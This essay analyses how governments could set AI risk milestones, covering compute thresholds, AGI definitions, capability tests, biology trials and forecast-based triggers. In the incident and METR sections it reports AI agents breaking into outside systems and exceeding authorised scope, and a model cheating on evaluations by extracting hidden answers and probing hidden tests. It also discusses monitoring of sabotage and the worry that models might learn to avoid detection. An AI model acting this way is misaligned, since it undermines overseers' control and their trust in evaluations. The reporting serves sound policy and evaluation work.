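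Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and says that the case for very high damage is probably weaker for the two hacking capabilities than for some of the others. But the hacking capabilities may have been more urgent, judging by the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026. When he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the damage from any of the six capabilities. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This is a reason for people without such ties to repeat the damage estimates, since the choice of milestones determines when those companies face costly duties.

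### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk", and attaches legal duties to them, including evaluation. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10²⁶.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. Suppose it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. The chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290. A regulator who knows the number of chips and the length of the training run can check the calculation without seeing the model, whereas a capability evaluation needs a model to test.

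Compute's weakness as a milestone is its indirect link to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute as an even less direct one. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but better training methods let developers achieve the same results with less compute.

*Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

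Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI changed how it divided its effort between two stages of training. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of data, then post-train it to improve how it reasons and responds. Until recently, pre-training used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways to use post-training, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate these allowed developers to cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

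This also broke a pattern that a legislator might have relied on, in which each GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pre-training alone to continue the pattern. Epoch AI expected the fall in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its compute, and some that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them.

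Dangerous abilities can also spread to smaller models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that abilities found in the most advanced models are likely to be widely available in less than a year in models that run on a personal computer. These smaller models are probably much cheaper to train. If a government lowers its threshold to cover them, it will also cover many harmless models.

Developers can also spend computation after training, by letting a model reason at length each time someone uses it. This computation does not count towards a training threshold, but it can change a model's performance greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. With the benchmark's standard software, the model scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The score does not always rise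 with effort, since it was 35.2% with the reasoning setting turned off. A government that knew only the training compute could not have predicted any of these scores.

Compute is fairly hard to misreport if a regulator can inspect the chips, but a developer may be able to choose which compute counts. For example, it might use a large model to generate training data for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that trained the large one. A rule has to specify this in advance, or companies will have an incentive to divide the work so that each model stays under the limit.

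The AI researcher Sara Hooker questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and argued that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) concedes some of the difficulties but replies that her criticism overlooks the purpose these thresholds can serve. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes that purpose as pre-selecting models for closer scrutiny.

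This is a good reason to keep a compute threshold, but not to attach a severe policy step to it. In February 2025 no known model had passed 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic warned that month that its next model might need safeguards against helping people make weapons.

### Estimated risk

If the concern is harm, the most direct milestone would be an unacceptable level of risk, such as a 1% chance each year that an AI model contributes to a catastrophic attack. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), notes that the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries already have international risk thresholds. But CFG acknowledges that those thresholds are based on scientific and experimental evidence that AI lacks.

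The risk from a model depends on how many people try to misuse it and on outside safeguards, as well as on its capability. Suppose Karnofsky's AI weapons adviser gives each attacker a 10% chance of success. If two people try each year, the expected number of catastrophes is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If one person tries every ten years, it is 0.01 a year, or one a century. The risk differs by a factor of twenty for the same capability, and nobody knows how many people would try. If attackers needed to order DNA and suppliers stopped nine in ten of their orders, the risk would fall tenfold with no change to the model.

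Estimated risk accounts for things that a capability test leaves out, but it is very hard to observe. It is also easy to game, since a company that wants to release a model can favour low estimates of how many people would misuse it. Even two honest experts could disagree about whether a model's risk had passed 1%. Such estimates are more useful beforehand, for deciding how capable a model must be before strict safeguards are justified.

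CFG's interim proposal would combine an upper limit on training compute with a model's capabilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents, replicating itself, and improving its own code. Experts would quantify these capabilities where they could, and revise them as evidence improved. CFG notes that radiology and food safety have also relied on expert consensus where experimental data were scarce.

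### Incidents

A catastrophe comes too late to serve as a milestone, and damage alone may not show that AI was responsible. Suppose a law had tightened AI safeguards after any cyberattack that cost $10 billion. By an estimate Karnofsky cites, the NotPetya attack did that much damage in 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. He adds that such losses reach tens of billions of dollars in some years, while many years have no attack on that scale. Such a law would need investigators who could establish what AI contributed, and it might still produce false alarms and misses.

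Smaller incidents can warn of larger ones. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that in 2026, AI models broke into outside companies' systems during testing by developers. A government could treat one confirmed case as a milestone, because people would probably agree on what had happened and there might be time to prevent something worse. But the developer is often the first to know, and a reporting threshold would give it a reason to look less carefully unless the law also required monitoring and protected staff who reported incidents.

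Researchers can also turn an incident into a test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran this test on its own models, so an outside body would need to repeat it before anyone based a rule on it. But such a test lets regulators check a model before release rather than wait for another break-in.

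### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across a very wide range of mental work. It is probably the most famous milestone in the field, but it is a poor one for policy.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to use AGI as a milestone in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the attempt from 2019, when Microsoft's commercial rights were to cover only OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but that was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. Under a later agreement, reported in December 2024, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. In October 2025, OpenAI announced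 that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. By April 2026 the companies seem to have given up on the milestone. OpenAI (2026) said its payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison takes this to mean that the clause is no longer in effect.

Both companies had good lawyers and a great deal of money at stake, but their definitions failed in different ways. Nobody had a way to measure whether a system outperformed humans at most valuable work, and a profit figure has little to do with danger. The agreement to use an expert panel settled who would decide, but the panel would still have needed a standard to apply.

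The difficulty has grown because AI has advanced unevenly. A model may excel at mathematics but still do much ordinary office work poorly. Toner, who writes on AI policy, argues that different definitions of AGI could therefore be met at very different times. She notes that serious people announced its arrival in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

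The disagreement intensified in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested the model with two harnesses, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's own features. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with it even when the reasoning setting was turned off.

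Both figures are genuine. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies' models. The adapted one is a better guide to what a customer could do with Astra, since any developer can use the same features, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. TNW also reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. A milestone based on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness, or a model could pass it with no further training.

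Even the higher score did not settle whether Astra was AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said AGI had arrived but gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra fell short of conventional definitions and that good results on particular benchmarks do not demonstrate general ability. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called Astra a major advance but did not claim the model was AGI, because its own puzzles have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

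If a law had required a developer to stop training more capable models within 30 days of reaching AGI, the definition of AGI would have almost entirely determined whether OpenAI had to stop after Astra's launch.

| Definition in the law | Duty after Astra's launch |
|---|---|
| "AGI", with no further definition | Unclear until a regulator or court chose between Brockman's view and Marcus's |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Unclear, because no agreed test covers most paid work |
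| Able to generate $100 billion in profits | Dependent on a financial forecast |
| Scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | None |
| Scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the developer's harness | Stop training |

Wider tests of paid work would not have made the second definition workable. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra well below the model it replaced on a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. A court would have had to weigh that result against near-perfect scores on other tests, and the 30 days would have run out long before the court finished.

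Such a law would also have changed what people were willing to say. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered any contract terms and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", in remarks quoted by the technology writer Siegler. He could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" with few consequences. If those words had obliged OpenAI to stop training, he would have had a strong reason to avoid them, and OpenAI's rivals would have had a reason to insist they were true.

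A legislature that fears what people call AGI would do better to name the specific abilities that worry it. If it fears that AI will speed up its own development, it could use Karnofsky's research milestone, which describes the work and compares the cost with that of human teams. If it fears hacking, OpenAI's reported score of 100% for Astra on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking skill, is more relevant than any puzzle game. A regulator could repeat that test without first deciding whether Astra was generally intelligent. It would need to repeat it because, as TNW reports, the magazine Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the previous model's published ExploitBench score from 5.5% to 11.5% after the launch.

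## Telling whether a milestone has been reached

The experiment that would settle whether an AI model has reached Karnofsky's weapons milestone is too dangerous to run. Researchers would have to recruit people with no relevant expertise, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine and textbooks, and tell both groups to make and release a weapon. Every real capability evaluation uses a safer and usually quicker test instead, so it measures only a proxy for the milestone.

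### From the ideal experiment to a question set

The closest substitute in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer is a laboratory trial that uses a harmless pathogen and focuses on the hardest parts of the job.

In another exercise, volunteers exchange messages with a human expert who plays the part of a future AI model. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it can't measure any particular model. It also tests whether expert advice helps a novice enough to create a real danger. Researchers can then turn the transcripts into quick automated tests, for example by giving a model a volunteer's photo of an experiment that is going wrong and comparing its diagnosis with the expert's.

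The cheapest tests are sets of chemistry or biology questions that a developer can give to every new model. One of the hardest is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profit SecureBio and several partners. Each question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the test-taker must identify the most likely cause. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%.

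An attacker has to do much more than diagnose a failed experiment. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology there, lists the other steps as obtaining materials, building and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. She says the risk is very hard to test from end to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of the process.

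### Why a fail is worth more than a pass

Simple tests can, within limits, rule out a capability, but they seldom show that a model has it. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through it, because answering questions is easier. But a model may answer well and still be a poor guide.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a new model has reached the milestone. A model that has reached it would pass a quiz 99% of the time, but one that has not would still pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance drops from 10% to about 0.3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 15%.

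How reassuring a fail is depends heavily on that 99%. If the testers use the model so badly that a dangerous one would fail one time in five, a fail leaves a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, instead of 0.3%. Later improvements can also give an existing model new abilities, so Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability. A pass can mislead too, if the model has memorised similar questions from its training data.

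Testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous questions. RAND found that removing the safeguards from models with published weights was trivial and cheap, so a refusal in testing is poor evidence that a determined user couldn't get an answer.

With a buffer, the developer acts once cheap tests no longer show that the model is clearly short of the milestone. The developer doesn't wait for proof that the model has reached it. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous model but causes more false alarms.

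Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argued that the buffer in Anthropic's first policy should be larger. One of her reasons was that the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, depend on the testers' skill and inventiveness, and real attackers may be better. She also pointed out that several models might be dangerous in combination even if each one falls below the threshold. A larger buffer on each model would not reliably prevent this.

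The right size for the buffer depends on the gap between doing well on a quiz and succeeding in a real laboratory. Until 2026 there was very little evidence on this.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with biology. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' filters for dangerous requests were off.

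The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of their five tasks formed the core sequence for producing a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and using both to make a virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

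Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. AI users were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is the trial's best evidence against a very large effect, but it deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

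The trial was too small for its main question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could change the result.

The trial also cannot show that the models fell short of the 10% success rate in Karnofsky's milestone. If the true rate on the core sequence were exactly 10%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would still happen about 11% of the time. A real attacker would also face steps that the trial left out, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would lower the rate. But an attacker might have longer than eight weeks, which could raise it.

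The computer-based study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A developer relying on that study would conclude that AI helps novices a great deal, while the laboratory trial suggests it helps modestly at most.

Some of the difference probably comes from the users. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any one AI model.

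Bad advice also played a part, which matters for predicting what later models will do. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the DNA task for SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right DNA fragments. Many had also requested wrong ones and, according to their notebooks, some then used them. Only 29 made their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

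Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so good advice might not have brought everyone else up to 41%. But choosing fragments is a computer task, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. The trial is a useful baseline for what novices can do, and fair evidence about AI in mid-2025. It can't show that today's models are equally unhelpful, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

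Repeating the trial for every model would be impractical. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Building a good question set costs a similar amount, but the delay is harder to accept because companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. He suggests running trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use in between. This works if a developer can tighten its safeguards when a trial reveals a problem, but a developer that has already published the model's weights cannot do so.

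Trials of whether AI helps skilled teams design new weapons would be harder still. Experts are difficult to recruit, and it is less clear what would count as success.

### Safeguards without proof in 2025

Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution, without waiting for the trial. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

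Google also strengthened its precautions that year, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The companies acted when cheap tests could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. The article adds that results from the virology test influenced such decisions.

This was a sensible use of a buffer because better evidence was months away, but it is less useful as a permanent rule. Once leading models all beat the experts, every new one will trigger the same warning, and the test will no longer distinguish a slightly helpful model from a very dangerous one.

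It is still unclear whether the 2025 alarms were false. The laboratory trial, in which Claude Opus 4 was one of the available models, found no significant benefit but was too small to rule one out. If the alarms were false, one harm was that the models refused to answer scientists' legitimate questions. The trial's co-author from METR thinks that using safeguards early helps developers reduce such mistakes. He also points out that filters for dangerous requests probably take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to show they are needed may not have them ready.

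### Three readings for one model

Tests also stop working when a model becomes too good for them. METR measures progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that it cheated more than any other public model tested in the same way (METR, 2026). In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking.

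The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. The last column shows what would have happened under a hypothetical rule requiring stronger safeguards at 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Safeguards required at 50 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes |
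| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Yes |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in the collection take 16 hours or longer.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but it is an expert judgment based partly on the developer's own figures, and a company or a court could dispute it in a way that they could not dispute a clear measurement. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the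 company's review changed none of its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A rule based on time horizons would need to specify in advance how to score cheating, and the right choice depends on which danger the rule is meant to address. For example, an AI model that breaks into a test to steal the answer has failed at software engineering, but the break-in is some evidence of hacking skill.

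METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of bad behaviour would therefore be a poor signal for relaxing safeguards unless someone had also tested the monitoring.

### Measuring automated AI research

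Software tests cover only part of what an AI researcher does. For example, they mostly leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. Work at a real company is also longer and messier than the test tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, conclude that test scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is. They propose fourteen measures, many of which would come from a company's own records. The table lists five, each with a reason other than automation that it might change.

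| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on research tasks | Scores rise | The answers leaked into the training data |
| Number of human researchers | Headcount falls | The company is short of money |
| Share of research spending that goes on computing | The share rises | Chips have become more expensive |
| Use of the company's computing power | More goes to running models internally | The company is doing more safety testing |
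| Actions that AI may take without human approval | The list grows | Managers have become less careful |

Because each measure has this problem, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If AI were making more of a company's high-stakes decisions while defects in its work were increasing, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

One of their proposed experiments would compare AI systems working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. If the AI systems did better without human partners, this would be fairly direct evidence that people no longer added much to those tasks. Such experiments are expensive, and results from different years may be hard to compare because human skill varies. Another experiment would instruct an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled copy of the company's systems, then count how often the company's monitoring caught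 it. This would test whether people could still oversee automated research, which matters as much for policy as how much of the research is automated.

None of the fourteen has a threshold at which a government should act. Chan and colleagues want companies to start collecting the data and governments to set up confidential reporting for the sensitive data.

Anthropic already publishes an overall figure for how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, which was 26% in August 2026. The company used its own models to rate the work. Outside researchers could check the figure by rating a random sample of the same tasks. Without such a check, the figure is useful for noticing a rapid change but is too easily influenced to serve as a binding trigger. If a law required a slowdown at 30%, Anthropic would have a reason to classify borderline tasks as led by people.

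The effect on the speed of research is also hard to infer from the share of work that AI leads. If the tasks that Claude led had previously taken 26% of everyone's working time, and AI cut that to zero, the whole job would take 74% as long and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the remaining work had to wait for experiments to finish. It could be much larger if AI also tried ideas that people would never have had time for.

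### How sure to be before acting

No available test gives certainty, so somebody has to decide how much doubt to accept. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule for this. If acting costs C and would avoid a loss of L, and the chance of that loss is p, then waiting has an expected loss of p × L. Acting is worthwhile when this is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C ÷ L.

If a set of safeguards costs $40 million and would prevent an attack costing $8 billion, the developer should apply it when the chance of the attack is above 0.5%. At 0.5%, the developer would respond to an average of 199 false alarms for every real one, and the 200 sets of safeguards would cost $8 billion, the same as the attack. A long run of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that the trigger is badly set. If the safeguards prevented only half of the damage, the threshold would double to 1%.

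The p in the rule is the chance of the harm, which is lower than the chance that a model has reached the milestone, because someone also has to misuse the model and succeed. Test results help estimate only part of this chance. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check estimates against, as weather forecasters have for thousands of past forecasts. If one expert puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 5%, under the rule the first would wait and the second would act. A larger possible loss makes the problem worse by lowering the threshold. For a catastrophe costing $8 trillion, the threshold for the same safeguards is 0.0005%, and no evaluation can distinguish a chance that small from zero.

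The rule is more helpful when governments have several measures to choose from, because cheap ones need much less certainty. Here are three, each compared with doing nothing:

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the identity of users who ask advanced biology questions | $1 million | $2 billion | 0.05% |
| Apply the full safeguards | $40 million | $8 billion | 0.5% |
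| Withdraw the model | $2 billion | $10 billion | 20% |

The two experts disagree about the full safeguards, but both should support identity checks, and neither should support withdrawing the model. A government could adopt the checks immediately and spend the time it gained on a better test.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers had a plan of this kind ready when they discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. The asteroid was roughly 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, had already agreed to issue a warning about any object wider than 10 metres with more than a 1% chance of impact. The estimated chance of impact passed 1% in late January 2025, and the network issued its warning within days.

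The steps that followed required few resources. Astronomers gave the asteroid priority on large telescopes, and space agencies discussed what they might do if the danger persisted. Under the agreed criteria, preparations on the ground would have begun only if the chance of impact had risen above 10%.

NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and had fallen to a few thousandths of one percent by the end of the month. Estimates commonly rise and then fall like this because early observations leave a wide range of possible paths, with Earth somewhere inside it. As the range narrows, Earth takes up a larger share of what remains, so the probability rises until new observations rule out an impact. The alarm was false in the sense that the asteroid will miss, but about 99 out of 100 alarms should be false at a 1% threshold, and nobody had spent much on this one.

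AI officials could copy the use of cheap steps at a low threshold and expensive ones at a higher threshold, but they would have much more trouble copying the measurement. Several centres independently calculate an asteroid's path from the same physics. Observing an asteroid doesn't change its orbit, whereas an AI model can sometimes detect a test and behave differently. Astronomers also settled the question within weeks using new telescope images. The closest equivalent for a biological milestone is a laboratory trial, and the 2025 trial took eight weeks to run and almost six more months to be published.

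## Setting the trigger early enough when progress is hard to forecast

If a safeguard takes a year to put in place, a government has to order it a year before models reach the milestone. Nobody knows when that will be, but a government that knows how fast scores are rising can calculate what models will score a year before the milestone, and act when they reach that score.

### From lead time to trigger

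Suppose a capability doubles every *T* months and the policy step has a lead time of *L* months. The capability will double *L* ÷ *T* times while officials and developers carry out the step, so the trigger can be no higher than:

trigger = milestone ÷ 2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, is a convenient measure for an example. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used nearly the same level, 167 hours, for METR's original forecast. It chose that level partly because new employees start to become useful after about a month, once they have learned how their company works, and a model with that horizon might be able to do the same.

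Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019. At that rate, a 12-month lead time allows 1.76 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 3.4, so the trigger is 160 hours ÷ 3.4, or about 47 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in the same period and the trigger falls to 20 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) fitted a doubling time of 89 days to models released since 2024. At that rate, the horizon grows seventeenfold in a year and the trigger is about 9 hours.

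IFP asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential, and the same arithmetic gives an answer. By METR's usual scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, though METR did not trust that figure. If it was right, a government that assumed the horizon doubles every 207 days had 14 months before it needed to act. A government that assumed doubling every four months had just over three months, and one that assumed doubling every 89 days was already late.

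Officials who pick the wrong doubling time can set the trigger too late or too early. If they set it at 47 hours and the true doubling time is 89 days, models reach the milestone five months after the trigger, seven months before the safeguard is ready. When the safeguard is ready, the horizon is about 800 hours. If they set the trigger at 9 hours and the true doubling time is 207 days, the safeguard is ready 16 months too soon. Acting too early wastes money and may deprive people of useful products, but it is plainly the better mistake when the danger could be catastrophic.

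### How long a law takes

Legislators introduced California's transparency law, SB 53, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. They introduced New York's RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, in January 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began 52 months later, in August 2025. The table gives the trigger for the 160-hour milestone at each of these lead times, and at 18 months.

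| Lead time | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (SB 53) | 47 hours | 20 hours | 9 hours |
| 18 months | 26 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 22 months (RAISE Act) | 17 hours | 3.5 hours | 52 minutes |
| 52 months (AI Act) | 48 minutes | 70 seconds | Under 3 seconds |

The first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, already had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, a government that needs as long as Europe did should therefore have started before GPT-4 came out. These examples also include only bills that passed.

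A legislature can avoid most of this delay by passing the law first and leaving only the safeguard for after the trigger. Estimates of the lead time without such a law vary widely. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, argued that the US government could already make companies slow frontier development with little setup time. One reader commented that no existing statute clearly allows this, and that a new one, followed by agency rules, would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. These are only readers' comments, but both have historical precedent, and it is risky to set a trigger that depends on Congress acting as it does in an emergency.

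The lead time also has to include the time needed to measure a model's capabilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and lists several recent models that had no published horizon, including GPT-5.5. If the tests and any earlier use inside the company add three months to a 12-month lead time, the trigger drops from 20 hours to 12, assuming a four-month doubling time.

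### Why the doubling time keeps moving

Some of the change in METR's figures came from changes to the test itself. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its collection, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old collection but 89 on the new one, because the new collection gave older models lower scores and newer models higher ones. With a lead time of 12 months, that difference would move the trigger from about 16 hours to 9, even though AI progress had not changed. METR considers the new collection better overall, but such revisions make it harder to write a fixed number into law.

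The choice of period matters even more. On the new tasks, METR's doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, which uses the old scores for the earliest models. Forecasters have to decide which of these trends the next year will resemble.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to examine a different source of error, the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size equals about five months of progress. A trigger could allow for this with a larger buffer.

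Estimates from Britain's tests of hacking ability changed faster than METR's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government published in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. With a 12-month lead time, that revision lowers the trigger from 35% of the milestone to 17%.

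Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend had predicted. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single break from the old one. Both models completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, which take up to 12 hours, so the tests had little room to measure further improvement. A separate Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, tested models up to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

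AISI also runs a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from AISI, reports that Mythos Preview, announced about two months after Opus 4.6, averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and also finished a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

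An official who counted only complete attacks would have seen the success rate jump from zero to three in ten. Counting the steps completed would have given about two months' warning, since Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway through the attack. A policy measure with a 12-month lead time would therefore have needed a trigger much easier to reach than a half-finished attack. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview could take over a well-protected company.

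### A speed-up inside one company

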